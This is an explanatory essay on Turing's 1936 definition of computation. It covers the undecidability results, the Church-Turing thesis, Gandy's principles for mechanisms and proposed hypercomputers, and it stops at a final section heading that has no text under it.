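# Turing's 1936 definition of computation and what it says about physical systems

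## How did Turing define computation in 1936?

A Turing machine is an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced these devices in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936) to define exactly what it is to compute something. He had in mind human clerks who worked out numbers on paper. Logicians, computer scientists and philosophers now also use his definition to say what physical systems compute, including closed boxes that an observer knows only by their responses to inputs. How well the definition supports this use depends on exactly what it specifies.

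Turing's definition builds on two older notions, functions and effective procedures. A function pairs each of its arguments with exactly one value. Doubling, for instance, pairs 3 with 6 and 4 with 8. A function in this sense is only the pairing and doesn't include a method for getting from 3 to 6. An effective procedure is a method for getting from argument to value, given as a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow with pencil and paper and without insight. The column addition taught in schools is an effective procedure for the function that pairs two numbers with their sum.

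Turing began with the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which the German logicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1928. The problem is whether there is an effective procedure for determining if any given statement of first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some") is provable. Someone could prove that such a procedure exists by writing it down, but proving that none exists means ruling out every possible procedure, including those nobody has thought of yet, and this requires a definition of what a procedure can do.

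### The machine

Turing's machine has a finite number of internal states, which he calls m-configurations. A tape runs through the machine and represents the clerk's paper. The tape is divided into squares, and each square is either blank or holds one symbol from a finite set. At any moment exactly one square is in the machine, and this is called the scanned square.

In a single move, the machine can print or erase a symbol on the scanned square, shift one square left or right, and change its m-configuration. The current m-configuration and the scanned symbol alone determine what it does. A symbol scanned earlier can affect a later move only if it changed the m-configuration or if the machine returns to its square. Turing also mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator chooses the next step, but he deals only with automatic machines.

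The m-configuration, the position of the scanned square and everything on the tape together describe the whole situation at a given stage. Turing calls this description the complete configuration, and a machine's run is a succession of complete configurations.

Modern textbooks compress the table of rules into a function δ that takes a state and a symbol and gives back a symbol to write, a direction and a next state:

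δ: Q × Σ → Σ × {L, R} × Q

where Q is the finite set of states and Σ the finite set of symbols. In this form the tape and the scanner are only aids to the imagination. Turing proposes no mechanism that would make a machine act on its table. Copeland, in *Computable Numbers*, remarks that he had no need to, since the machines are abstractions. The omission costs nothing until someone asks whether a particular physical object is one of these machines.

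The symbols fall into two classes. The figures, 0 and 1, make up the result, and the machine never erases them. All other symbols are rough notes to "assist the memory", which the machine may erase once they are no longer needed. Turing keeps the classes apart by putting figures on alternate squares and notes on the squares in between.

### A machine that prints 010101...

Turing's first example machine prints 0 and 1 alternately, forever. It has four m-configurations, labelled here with Copeland's letters a, b, c and d instead of Turing's less familiar characters. The machine starts in m-configuration a with a blank tape.

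| m-configuration | Scanned square | Operations | Next m-configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, shift right | b |
| b | blank | shift right | c |
| c | blank | print 1, shift right | d |
| d | blank | shift right | a |

The squares are numbered from 1, beginning at the starting square and counting to the right. In a, on blank square 1, the machine prints 0, shifts to square 2 and passes into b. In b, on blank square 2, it prints nothing, shifts to square 3 and passes into c. There it prints 1, shifts to square 4 and passes into d. On square 4 it prints nothing, shifts to square 5 and returns to a. The tape now reads 0, blank, 1, blank, and the machine is in a on a blank square, as it was at the start. The next four moves therefore put 0 on square 5 and 1 on square 7, and so on without end. The table needs no line for a scanned 0 or 1 because the machine only shifts right,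 onto squares it has not yet visited.

The next figure depends on the last one printed, but this machine never goes back to read it. The m-configuration alone carries that information, so on a blank square the machine prints one figure in a and the other in c. Turing then gives a shorter table for the same sequence, with a single m-configuration and lines that can contain several shifts. On a blank square the machine prints 0, on a 0 it shifts two squares right and prints 1, and on a 1 it shifts two squares right and prints 0. This machine gets the information from the last figure on the tape instead of from its m-configuration.

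His next example uses the rough notes to print 001011011101111..., in which each run of 1s is one longer than the run before. The machine goes back over the latest run and writes an x on the spare square beside each 1. It returns to the end and prints a 1. Then it finds an x, erases it and prints another 1 at the end, repeating these steps until no x remains. Finally it prints a 0 and starts again. A run of three 1s leaves three x's, so the next run has four 1s. The machine has only five m-configurations, but the runs grow without limit because the count is kept on the tape, which never runs out.

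### Sequences, numbers and functions

Turing calls a machine circular if it prints only finitely many figures, and circle-free if it goes on printing them forever. A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some circle-free machine prints it. With a point in front, the sequence becomes the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1. For example, 010101... gives 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ..., which is 1/3. A number is computable if it differs by a whole number from one that a circle-free machine prints, so 4/3 and 7/3 are also computable. Turing shows that π, *e* and all real algebraic numbers (the real roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients) are computable.

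The word "circular" is misleading, because a machine that is circular in Turing's sense prints only finitely many figures but need not loop. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the example of a machine that searches for twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two, and prints one more figure for each pair it finds. If there are only finitely many pairs, the machine is circular, but it never repeats itself, because after the last pair it keeps checking larger and larger numbers forever without finding another.

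A machine that never stops can still model an algorithm, even if an algorithm is defined as a procedure that must end. Hodges (2007) explains in *Alan Turing* that computing each single figure is a task that ends. There is no general limit on the time or tape the machine may need for the next figure, but a circle-free machine always produces it eventually, and the same finite table is enough for infinitely many figures.

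Turing's machine starts on a blank tape and takes no input. He defines computable functions through the sequences such machines print, using the 0s as dividers. A function φ of whole numbers is computable if there is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s in which, for every *n*, the number of 1s between the *n*th 0 and the next is φ(*n*). The sequence 001011011101111... has no 1s between its first two 0s, then one, then two, then three, so it represents the function *n* − 1. Doubling would appear as 0110111101111110... The machine prints the values for all arguments in order, so a reader finds the value for 3 by counting the 1s between the third and fourth 0s.

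The format that is now standard came later. In 1947 the American logician Emil Post revised the machine by dropping the alternate squares and letting it stop when it reaches a state for which the table has no action. Textbooks by Stephen Kleene (1952) and Martin Davis (1958) adopted parts of his version. An argument is now written on the tape before the machine starts, and the value is what is on the tape when it stops. Both need a convention for reading marks as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* writes the number *n* as *n* + 1 copies of 1, so that even zero leaves a mark, and separates two arguments with a single 0.

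Under that convention, a machine that adds 3 and 4 starts at the left end of 1111011111. It erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0 in the gap and changes it to a 1, which leaves an unbroken block of nine 1s. It then returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and stops on the leftmost of the remaining eight, which stand for 7. The machine's table has four states and a halting state, and it works for any two numbers, however large.

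The two formats agree for functions that have a value for every argument. Given a machine that answers one argument at a time, one can build another that prints a 0, then goes through the arguments in order and prints each value as a run of 1s followed by a 0. Conversely, given a machine that prints the whole list, one can find the value for argument *n* by running it until the (*n* + 1)th 0 appears and counting the 1s between that 0 and the previous one. Turing's 1936 definition can therefore be restated in terms of inputs and outputs: a function is Turing-computable if a single machine, started on any argument, stops with the right value.

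The word "single" matters because, for any one argument, there is always a machine that just prints the right value and stops. The definition requires one finite table that works for all the arguments. It sets no limit on resources such as memory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some Turing-computable functions may need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

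### Machines as numbers

A table of rules is a finite piece of text, and Turing turns it into a whole number. Each line of the table becomes a string of five items: the m-configuration, the scanned symbol, the symbol to print, the shift and the next m-configuration. Let q1 to q4 stand for a to d, S0 for the blank, S1 for 0 and S2 for 1. The top line of the 010101 machine is then q1 S0 S1 R q2. Next, replace each q by a D with as many A's after it as its index, and each S by a D with as many C's. The line becomes DADDCRDAA. Last come the digits, 1 for A, 2 for C, 3 for D, 4 for L, 5 for R, 6 for N (no shift) and 7 for the semicolon that closes a line, which gives 3133253117. Treat the other three lines in the same way, join the results, and the machine has the description number

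31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317.

Anyone who knows the code can work back from the number to the table.

Adding an unused line to a machine's table changes its description number but not the sequence it computes. Turing's example is a line that says what to do in state a when the scanned symbol is 0. The 010101 machine never scans a 0, so the line never applies. One can add any number of such lines, or swap two lines, as Copeland points out, and each change gives a new description number without changing the sequence. The table and the blank tape together determine every move, and therefore every figure the machine prints. So, as Turing puts it on page 241, each computable sequence has at least one description number, but no description number corresponds to more than one computable sequence. The description number of a circular machine doesn't correspond to any computable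 sequence.

It follows that the computable sequences can be listed in order of their smallest description numbers. Georg Cantor had shown in the nineteenth century that no list contains every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Turing machines therefore cannot compute most such sequences, though this reasoning does not give an example of one they cannot compute.

Since a description is only text, another machine can work on it. Turing constructs a universal machine, U, which starts with the description of some machine M on its tape and prints the sequence that M would print. U writes M's complete configurations one after another to the right of the description, in the same letters. In each round, it finds the m-configuration and scanned symbol in the latest complete configuration and compares that pair, letter by letter, with the beginning of each line in the description until one matches. It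 then writes the next complete configuration as that line directs, and if the line prints a 0 or a 1, U prints that figure too. U only needs to find, mark, compare, copy and erase strings of letters to do this. Its own table never changes, and it can compute something else if a different description is put on its tape, which is why Copeland calls it the stored-programme computer in abstract form.

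### What no machine can decide

A diagonal argument seems at first to show that the list of computable sequences cannot exist. Let α*n* be the *n*th sequence on the list, and let β be the sequence whose *n*th figure is 1 if the *n*th figure of α*n* is 0, and 0 if it is 1. If β is computable, it is somewhere on the list, say at place K. But then its Kth figure must differ from itself, which is impossible.

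Turing says the mistake is to assume that β is computable. To print β, a machine would have to produce the list by going through the description numbers and picking out those that belong to circle-free machines. If a machine could do that, β would be computable and the contradiction would follow, so no machine can do it. Turing says this proof is sound but may leave the reader with a feeling that "there must be something wrong", and he gives another that shows how the supposed machine would fail.

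Suppose a machine D could correctly determine, from any description number, whether the machine it describes is circle-free. We could then build a machine H from D and the universal machine. H runs D on 1, 2, 3 and so on in turn. When D rejects a number, H goes on to the next. When D accepts one, H adds one to a running count R, simulates the machine with that number until it has the first R figures of its sequence, and prints the Rth. H therefore prints the first figure of the first circle-free machine's sequence, the second figure of the second machine's, and so on down the diagonal, this time without reversing any figures.

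H is itself circle-free. D always finishes its test, H simulates only machines that D has accepted, and there are infinitely many circle-free machines, so H always goes on to print another figure.

But H has a description number too, K. When H reaches K, D must accept it, since H is circle-free. H must then find the Rth figure of the sequence that machine K prints, which is H's own sequence. H has already printed the first R − 1 figures. To find the Rth, it has to simulate itself until the simulation prints its Rth figure, and then print that figure. But the simulated H reaches the same instruction and starts its own simulation, so the Rth figure never appears. H therefore never prints more than R − 1 figures, which makes it circular. D cannot classify K correctly, so no such machine as D exists.

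The result rules out only a general method for deciding whether a machine is circle-free. A person might still decide the question for particular machines, and for the 010101 machine it is easy. Turing considers the sequence whose *n*th figure is 1 if *n* describes a circle-free machine and 0 if it does not. The sequence is well defined, but no single table produces all its figures. For all Turing knew in 1936, one could still work out as many of them as one liked, provided that one found an essentially new method from time to time.

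Turing then turns to a simpler-looking question, whether a given machine ever prints a 0. Suppose a machine E could always determine this. For any machine M, let M1 be the same machine except that it prints some other mark in place of its first 0, let M2 do the same for its first two 0s, and so on. A machine G could then run E on M and each of these machines in turn, printing a 0 whenever E finds one that never prints 0. G would never print a 0 if M prints infinitely many, but would eventually print one if M prints only finitely many. Running E on G would therefore determine whether M prints infinitely many 0s. The same method works for 1s, and the two results together would determine whether M is circle-free. No machine can do this in general, so E cannot exist.

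Turing uses this result to settle the decision problem. For each machine M, he writes a formula of first-order logic that is provable exactly if M at some point prints a 0. A machine that could recognise the provable formulas could therefore tell which machines print a 0. No machine can do that, so no machine can recognise the provable formulas. If Turing machines can compute everything an effective procedure can (a claim now called the Church-Turing thesis, which Turing defends separately), then no effective procedure can recognise them either. The American logician Alonzo Church reached the same conclusion in the same year from a different definition, and Turing added an appendix to show that the two definitions agree.

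Most people now learn this result through the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a program *h* solves it. Then we can write a program *q* that takes a program *p* as input and uses *h* to determine whether *p* stops when given its own text. *q* loops forever if *p* would stop, and stops otherwise. When *q* is given its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so no program can solve the halting problem.

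This argument does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, though textbooks regularly credit it to that paper. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper never uses the word "halt" and makes no provision for the machines to stop. They find the argument in Kleene's 1952 book and the name "halting problem" in Davis's 1958 book. They still accept the claim that Turing "essentially" proved the result, because the printing problem turns easily into the halting problem. If a program prints a special symbol just before it stops, asking whether it stops is the same as asking whether it prints that symbol.

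Hamkins and Nenu explain that deciding whether a machine is circle-free is strictly harder than deciding whether a program halts. To show that a program halts, one has to point to only a single stage of its run, whereas to show that a machine is circle-free, one has to show that for every *n* it eventually prints *n* figures. Even a halting oracle, an imagined device that answers every instance of the halting problem correctly, would not enable a machine to decide circle-freeness in general. Hodges says that the change from one formulation to the other has no fundamental significance, and he is right in that both show there is a limit to what machines can decide. But the theorem Turing proved first is weaker than the one that usually bears his name, because it is easier to prove that a harder problem has no solution.

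### Process and result

People use the word "computation" for both the process and the result in Turing's definition. In the process, each complete configuration follows from the one before by a line of the table. The result is the sequence of figures or, in the modern format, the pairing of arguments with values. The two tables for 010101... give the same result by different processes. One machine passes through four m-configurations and never scans a figure, while the other has a single m-configuration, and what it prints depends on the figure it has just printed.

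A result is Turing-computable if there exists a machine that produces it, even if nobody can say which machine that is. In a correction published in 1937, Turing's reasoning showed that there must be machines that print the binary digits of Euler's constant (a number, about 0.577, that arises when one compares the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... with the logarithm), but he could not describe any of them. One can calculate closer and closer bounds on the constant, but if it equalled a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, the bounds might stay on either side of that fraction forever and never settle the next digit. Nobody then knew whether it was such a fraction.

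The same difficulty affects ordinary addition. Suppose a machine receives the programs for two computable numbers and has to print the decimal digits of their sum. If the numbers begin 0.2222... and 0.7777..., the sum begins either 0.9999... or 1.0000..., depending on whether a carry arrives from further right, and no finite stretch of these digits can rule out a carry. The sum of two computable numbers is always computable, but as Hamkins and Nenu explain, no machine can turn every pair of programs for digits into a program for the digits of the sum. Present-day mathematicians avoid this problem by representing a number with a program that produces fractions within 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of it, instead of its digits, which makes addition easy. Exactly the same numbers are computable under both definitions, but the programs that represent them differ, and so does what another machine can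 compute when given those programs as input.

A function is thus Turing-computable if some table of rules would produce its values. The definition does not specify how any particular clerk, calculator or closed box that gives those values arrives at them.

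## Why would a definition modelled on human clerks apply to physical systems in general?

Turing's machine is a simplified model of a human clerk. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living, and the tape, the scanned square and the m-configurations stand for that person's paper, field of view and state of mind. The definition applies to calculators, chemical reactions or planets only if they share the features of the clerk that it relies on. Turing lists these features in section 9 of his paper, where he argues that his machines can compute every number a person can.

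### Turing's analysis of the clerk

Turing admits that any argument for this claim must rest on intuition. He begins with a clerk who writes on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and removes whatever the clerk could do without.

Turing first replaces the clerk's two-dimensional paper with a one-dimensional tape. Schoolchildren sometimes use the second dimension in arithmetic, but Turing thinks they could always avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) reports that Robin Gandy, Turing's only PhD student, later complained that Turing argued this "much too briefly". Squares that touch on a sheet a hundred squares wide may be a hundred squares apart on a tape, so one step on the sheet can require many steps on the tape.

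Turing then assumes that the clerk uses only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so little that nobody could tell them apart. A footnote makes this precise by treating a symbol as a pattern of ink in a unit square. The distance between two symbols depends on how much ink must be moved, and how far, to turn one into the other. Any infinite set of these patterns contains pairs that are arbitrarily close together. The restriction has little effect, because the clerk can use a string of symbols in place of a new one, as we do when we write 17.

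The next premise is that there is a bound B on the number of squares the clerk can observe at one moment, because nobody can take in a long string at a glance. For example, nobody can see at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number (the first has sixteen nines, the second fifteen). There is also a bound L on how far the clerk's attention can move in one step. Jumping straight to "Theorem 12" from any distance may seem to break this bound, but Turing replies that such jumps work only while the numbers are short. To find Theorem 157767733443477, the reader has to compare numbers figure by figure, perhaps ticking the figures off in pencil, so the search is a series of small steps.

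The clerk also has only finitely many states of mind, for the same reason that there are only finitely many symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would be so similar that the clerk would confuse them. The state of mind and the observed symbols together determine what the clerk does next, and a simple operation changes at most one symbol.

A finite table can therefore describe everything the clerk does. Suppose the clerk has 10 states of mind, uses 3 symbols (counting the blank) and observes 4 squares at a time. The squares can hold 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 different strings, so a table with 810 lines covers every combination of string and state of mind, however rich or mysterious each state of mind may be. A machine that scans four squares at once can follow this table. An ordinary Turing machine can do the same by scanning the squares one after another and using extra m-configurations to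 record the symbols it has scanned.

Turing also gives a version of his argument without states of mind, for readers who distrust talk of them. The clerk can stop at any point, forget everything and resume later, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to continue. Turing imagines a clerk who does only one step at a sitting, so each note must tell him how to carry out one step and write the next note. The note and the symbols on the tape together contain everything that matters about the state of the work, and both are strings of symbols. If exact rules relate the strings at each step to those at the next, a machine can write out the whole sequence.

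The logician Kurt Gödel objected to the premise that the states of mind are finite in number. He thought that the mind constantly develops as it is used, so the number of its distinguishable states might tend towards infinity. The 810-line table doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes a finite number of states. The note of instructions is a better answer, because a clerk who works by rote has to be able to hand the job to his forgetful later self. If this requires his mind to develop, he is not following an effective procedure.

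### The Church-Turing thesis

In this way Turing defended the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that whatever an effective procedure can compute is Turing-computable. The converse is easy to show, since a person can work through any machine's table with pencil and paper.

Some of the evidence for Turing's definition is its long record without counterexamples. Every function for which people have found an effective procedure has turned out to be Turing-computable, and every known way of building new procedures from old ones has a counterpart for Turing machines. An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, failed this test in 1928, when Wilhelm Ackermann described a function that is not among them but that a clerk can calculate. The primitive recursive functions arise from the simplest arithmetic by repeating steps a number of times fixed in advance, and for a few years after 1923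 one could hope that they were all the functions people can calculate. Turing's diagonal sequence β is not a counterexample to his definition, because nobody has an effective procedure for writing it down.

Independent definitions also agree with Turing's. Church used recursion and a system of repeated substitution called the lambda calculus, and Post, the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov and others added their own. All of them pick out exactly the functions that Turing machines compute. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error that they all share. Their agreement can't rule it out, because equivalent definitions are either all right or all wrong. Turing's analysis is therefore the strongest argument for the thesis, since it starts from what a clerk can do rather than from another formal system. Gödel rejected Church's proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and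 seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

Logicians disagree about whether anyone could prove the thesis. *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?* (Boker and Dershowitz, 2022) sets out both sides. Sceptics say that a proof would need assumptions about effective calculation, and that anyone who doubted the thesis would doubt those assumptions instead. Defenders answer that every proof in mathematics starts from axioms. Turing placed a closely related claim "between a theorem and a definition". Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, consider the thesis an unusually successful explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's term for replacing an inexact everyday concept with an exact one. They find the concept of *feasible* computation much harder to replace, because specialists in some fields count even reading the whole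 input as too much work, while those in most other fields ignore that work.

### From clerks to machines

None of this evidence concerns machines in general. The definitions that agree all describe what a person can calculate by rote, so their agreement cannot rule out a device that does something no person could imitate. The computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1980 that this agreement had revealed the most general kind of machine there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this inference is a fallacy, and it seems to be right.

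The move from clerks to machines had begun by 1937, when Church reviewed Turing's paper. He wrote that a sequence is computable if one can devise a machine "occupying a finite space and with working parts of a finite size" that writes down as many of its terms as one likes, given enough time. Church mentioned the human calculator only as a particular case. Turing had said nothing about the size of the machine or its parts. Hodges calls the summary "curiously inaccurate" but finds no sign that Turing minded. In his doctoral thesis under Church, Turing described computable operations as those that a machine could carry out. According to Hodges, neither man examined what it means for a machine to occupy a finite space, though both worked among leading experts on quantum theory and relativity.

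Several of Turing's premises rest on facts about people. He set the bounds B and L because a person can take in only so much at a glance and recognise only nearby squares at once. Sieg and Byrnes (1999), in *An abstract model for parallel computations*, trace his restrictions to the limits of human memory. A machine need not have these limits. If it has a million cells that all change at once, it alters a million symbols in one step, while the clerk would alter one.

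Other premises carry over more easily. Any device that tells marks apart with limited precision can use only finitely many marks of a given size, and the same goes for its internal states. In any deterministic device, the present situation fixes what happens next. The argument still needs a reason why each small change in a device should depend on only a limited part of its surroundings, and this reason cannot come from human eyesight or memory.

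### Gandy's theorem

Gandy looked for that reason in physics. In *Church's Thesis and Principles for Mechanisms* (1980) he considered "discrete deterministic mechanical devices", which move in separate steps and involve no randomness. He wanted to include devices that do many things at once, such as John Conway's Game of Life, a square grid in which every cell is either on or off and all the cells update together. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and the states of its eight neighbours. For instance, a cell that is on goes off if fewer than two of its neighbours are on.

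Gandy laid down four principles, which Copeland and Shagrir (2007), in *Physical Computation*, restate informally:

1. *Form of description.* The device passes through a series of states, and a fixed rule F turns each state into the next, giving S₀, F(S₀), F(F(S₀)) and so on.
2. *Limitation of hierarchy.* A state consists of parts, which may have parts of their own, but there is a fixed limit to how deep this nesting goes.
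3. *Unique reassembly.* The basic parts are of bounded size and come in a limited number of types, and each state is a unique assembly of them.
4. *Local causation.* Each piece of the next state depends only on a bounded piece of the present one.

The fourth principle serves the same purpose as Turing's B and L. Gandy bases it on two physical assumptions, that nothing travels faster than light and that a device's parts cannot be smaller than a certain size. Suppose a step takes a billionth of a second. Light travels about 30 centimetres in that time, so nothing further away can affect a given part during the step. If no part is smaller than a cubic millimetre, a sphere of that radius holds at most about 113 million parts. Because the number of parts and the number of types of part are both limited, the parts can form only finitely many arrangements, and a finite table can list what follows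 from each.

In the Game of Life, the relevant region is nine cells, which can be on or off in 2⁹ = 512 ways. A Turing machine can work out the next grid by going from cell to cell, looking up each group of nine in a table with 512 lines and writing the new grid beside the old one. It is far slower than the grid but gets the same result. Gandy proved that a Turing machine can compute anything that any device obeying the four principles can compute. His proof also covers harder cases, including devices with any number of processors that print on the same stretch of tape.

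The theorem applies to a real device only if the device obeys the principles, and Gandy knew that many imaginable devices don't. Newtonian physics sets no upper limit on speed, so a Newtonian machine could use messengers that travel at any speed, or rigid rods of any length, and a part could then respond within one step to something arbitrarily far away. Gandy also excluded "essentially analogue" devices, whose working quantities vary continuously, and devices with a random element.

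Gandy also argued that if any of his principles is weakened significantly, in almost any way, every function becomes calculable. Without local causation, for example, F could pair whole states with whole states in any way at all, including ways that encode the answers to the halting problem. Gandy seems to have thought this absurd. Copeland and Shagrir disagree, because they hold that a function is computable only relative to some set of resources, and that which resources the world provides is a question for physics. Their reply is convincing, though limited. Gandy's argument shows how much the principles exclude, but it gives no reason to think that nature obeys them.

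Copeland and Shagrir also point out that the principles don't restrict the time between steps. They imagine two machines that share a tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. Suppose that the laws of some universe make the second machine print a 0 after the *n*th 1 if and only if the *n*th Turing machine halts. If the first and third Turing machines halt and the second doesn't, the tape begins 10110. No Turing machine can print the whole sequence, even though each of the two machines only repeats one symbol. The uncomputability comes entirely from the timing, and the example gives no reason to expect such timing in our universe.

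Gandy's theorem also left out quantum systems, since his devices are classical. In *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, Arrighi and Dowek (2011) proved a quantum version, again from assumptions such as limits on how densely information can be packed and how fast it can travel. Standard quantum computers may solve some problems much faster than ordinary computers, but they compute no new functions. Arrighi and Dowek note that quantum theory as it stands could still allow violations of the physical Church-Turing thesis, and they use their assumptions to exclude them.

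### The bold thesis and the modest thesis

The phrase "physical Church-Turing thesis" covers claims of very different strength. The bold thesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls it, is that every physical process is Turing-computable. The physicist David Deutsch's 1985 principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, is a similar claim. The modest thesis is that every function a *usable* device computes is Turing-computable, where "usable" means roughly that a person can give the device an argument and read off the value. In Boker and Dershowitz's version, a person using any physical device, with finite but unlimited time and resources, can systematically compute only Turing-computable functions of the whole numbers. They exclude anything that natural systems may calculate "for their own, internal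 consumption".

The bold thesis is hard to state. If it means that a Turing machine can reproduce every physical process exactly, it conflicts with classical physics, in which a system's states form a continuum and most have no finite description. It could instead mean that a Turing machine can approximate every process as closely as one likes, but whether that is true is an open question. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the ordinary equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate that closely, though nobody knows whether such starting conditions can occur.

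A stronger form of the bold thesis is that a Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf showed that this is false for certain quantum models, though Cubitt admits that the models are rather artificial. They encoded the halting problem in whether a material has a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. A Turing machine may still be able to simulate a system without being able to answer every question about it. For example, it can simulate any other Turing machine step by step, but no Turing machine can tell in every case whether another will stop.

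#### Radioactive decay

Suppose that a counter monitors a radioactive sample forever, writing 1 for each second in which at least one atom decays and 0 for every other second. Turing machines can compute only a vanishingly small share of all infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. If every sequence is equally likely, the probability that the sample produces an uncomputable one is 1. The probability is also 1 if the 1s must have some particular frequency. Most physicists believe that decay is really random, although it is not under some interpretations of quantum mechanics. If it is random, the bold thesis is false.

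The modest thesis survives because the sample doesn't compute anything. Computing a function means giving the right value for each argument, and neither 0 nor 1 is the right result for the tenth second. A second sample would produce a different sequence, and neither sequence would help anyone find out whether the tenth program halts. Hodges compares random sequences with the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, whose digits also have no pattern but encode the answers to halting questions. He says access to Ω would be like drawing on "infinite wisdom", whereas a random number contains no useful knowledge.

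A random element could extend what a machine can compute if it produced a 1 with probability α, where α is an uncomputable number. The machine could estimate α more and more closely by counting the 1s over longer runs, and so recover its digits. Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved in 1956 that a machine with such an element can compute whatever is computable from α. The extra power comes from the exact value of α, and randomness is only the means of reading it.

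#### Exact quantities

An exact quantity could in theory hold the answers to infinitely many questions. Let *r* be the number between 0 and 1 whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the *n*th Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't. If a rod were exactly *r* metres long, measuring it would solve the halting problem. The computer scientist Lenore Blum and her colleagues studied idealised machines that do arithmetic on arbitrary real numbers, and showed that such machines can compute any function of the whole numbers by storing its values in a single constant like *r*.

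But measuring the rod would not work. The thirty-fourth binary digit of a length in metres stands for less than the width of an atom, and a rod made of atoms has no exact length beyond that point. As Hodges explains, there are fractions as close as one likes to any uncomputable number, so nobody can tell from a measurement of finite precision whether any quantity, length or otherwise, is uncomputable. Physicists also rely on the later digits of a quantity mattering less and less, whereas this method depends on them. And cutting the rod to the right length would require the answers it was supposed to supply. Until somebody shows how to prepare or measure a quantity with unlimited precision, the rod is not a counterexample to the modest thesis.

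In a 1993 manuscript, which Copeland and Shagrir quote at length, Gandy tried to deal with analogue devices more ingenious than a measuring rod. Suppose someone offers an analogue machine that determines whether each program numbered below some limit J halts. Gandy claimed that nobody could design such a machine to get every answer right without already knowing an upper bound on the number of steps taken by the slowest of these programs that halts. Anyone with such a bound wouldn't need the machine, since they could run each program for that many steps and see whether it had stopped. Gandy considered his claim a challenge rather than a theorem.

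The physicist Tien Kieu responded by proposing a quantum computer that would produce the bound itself, with a probability of error as small as one likes. Hodges objects that the proposal requires infinite precision and that it would still take forever to become certain of an answer. So Kieu's proposal has not refuted Gandy's claim, though the claim remains unproved.

### Two proposed hypercomputers

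A hypercomputer is a device that computes a function no Turing machine computes. The best-known proposals are for devices that would compute in ordinary steps but fit infinitely many of them into a finite time.

The accelerating Turing machine determines whether a program halts by speeding up as it runs. Its first step takes one second, its second half a second, its third a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2, the machine completes all its steps within two seconds, even if there are infinitely many. To test a program, it writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to a 1 only if the program halts. After two seconds, the square holds the right answer.

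An accelerating Turing machine completes each step in half the time of the one before, which requires a world without a speed limit. If the first step takes one second, the squares are a centimetre wide and the scanner moves one square per step, the scanner has to travel faster than light on the thirty-sixth step. Newtonian physics would allow that, but relativity forbids it. Hodges thinks even the word "accelerating" is an understatement, because such a machine could finish any computation, or an infinite series of them, in as short a time as we like.

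In 2001 the mathematician Brian Davies described a design that keeps speeds within a limit. Each machine carries out one step of the simulation, then builds a smaller and faster copy of itself to do the next. The whole infinite series takes up little more room than the first machine. That machine checks whether a signal comes back within, say, a minute. This design instead requires matter that can be divided forever without changing its properties. We now know that matter consists of atoms, which rules this out, though the assumption would have seemed reasonable to a physicist in 1850.

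The relativistic computer is harder to dismiss because it satisfies both of Gandy's physical assumptions. In general relativity, two clocks can measure different amounts of elapsed time. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, one traveller can go on forever while another reaches, after a finite time on his own clock, a point from which the first traveller's whole journey lies in the past. Itamar Pitowsky, David Malament and Mark Hogarth worked out how to compute with such a spacetime, and Gábor Etesi and István Németi later proposed using a large rotating black hole. The user falls into the black hole while an ordinary computer stays outside, simulates a program and sends a signal if the program halts. If the user has received no signal by a certain moment, the program never halts.

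Each part of this arrangement is an ordinary digital device, but the physics is speculative. The spacetime inside a real black hole would have to match the idealised solution, and the computer would have to run forever, with a memory that never fills up. Copeland and Shagrir cite the philosophers of physics John Earman and John Norton, who found that the possibility of such a spacetime depends on unsolved problems in general relativity. One of these is whether singularities, the places where the theory breaks down, are always hidden from observers. Németi and his colleagues are more hopeful, and say that the design doesn't conflict with any accepted scientific principle and that people might even build it someday.

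Copeland and Shagrir argue that the machine escapes Gandy's theorem because it violates his first principle, which requires a fixed rule to produce each state from the one before, even though nothing in the machine exceeds the speed of light or falls below a minimum size. When the program never halts, the user ends up having received no signal, and no state of the computer comes immediately before that final state, because an endless run has no last step. The machine is still deterministic in the ordinary sense, since the starting conditions fully determine the outcome. Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak conclude that Gandy's argument fails and that his claim about discrete deterministic devices is an open empirical hypothesis.

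It is less clear that the relativistic computer would refute the modest thesis. Boker and Dershowitz's version requires finite resources, and a computer that runs forever uses infinite time even if only a minute passes for its user. The user also gets only one answer, inside a black hole, and cannot come back to ask about a second program. Whether such a machine would compute the halting function depends on what a device must do to count as computing a function.

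## What does it mean to say that a closed box computes a function?

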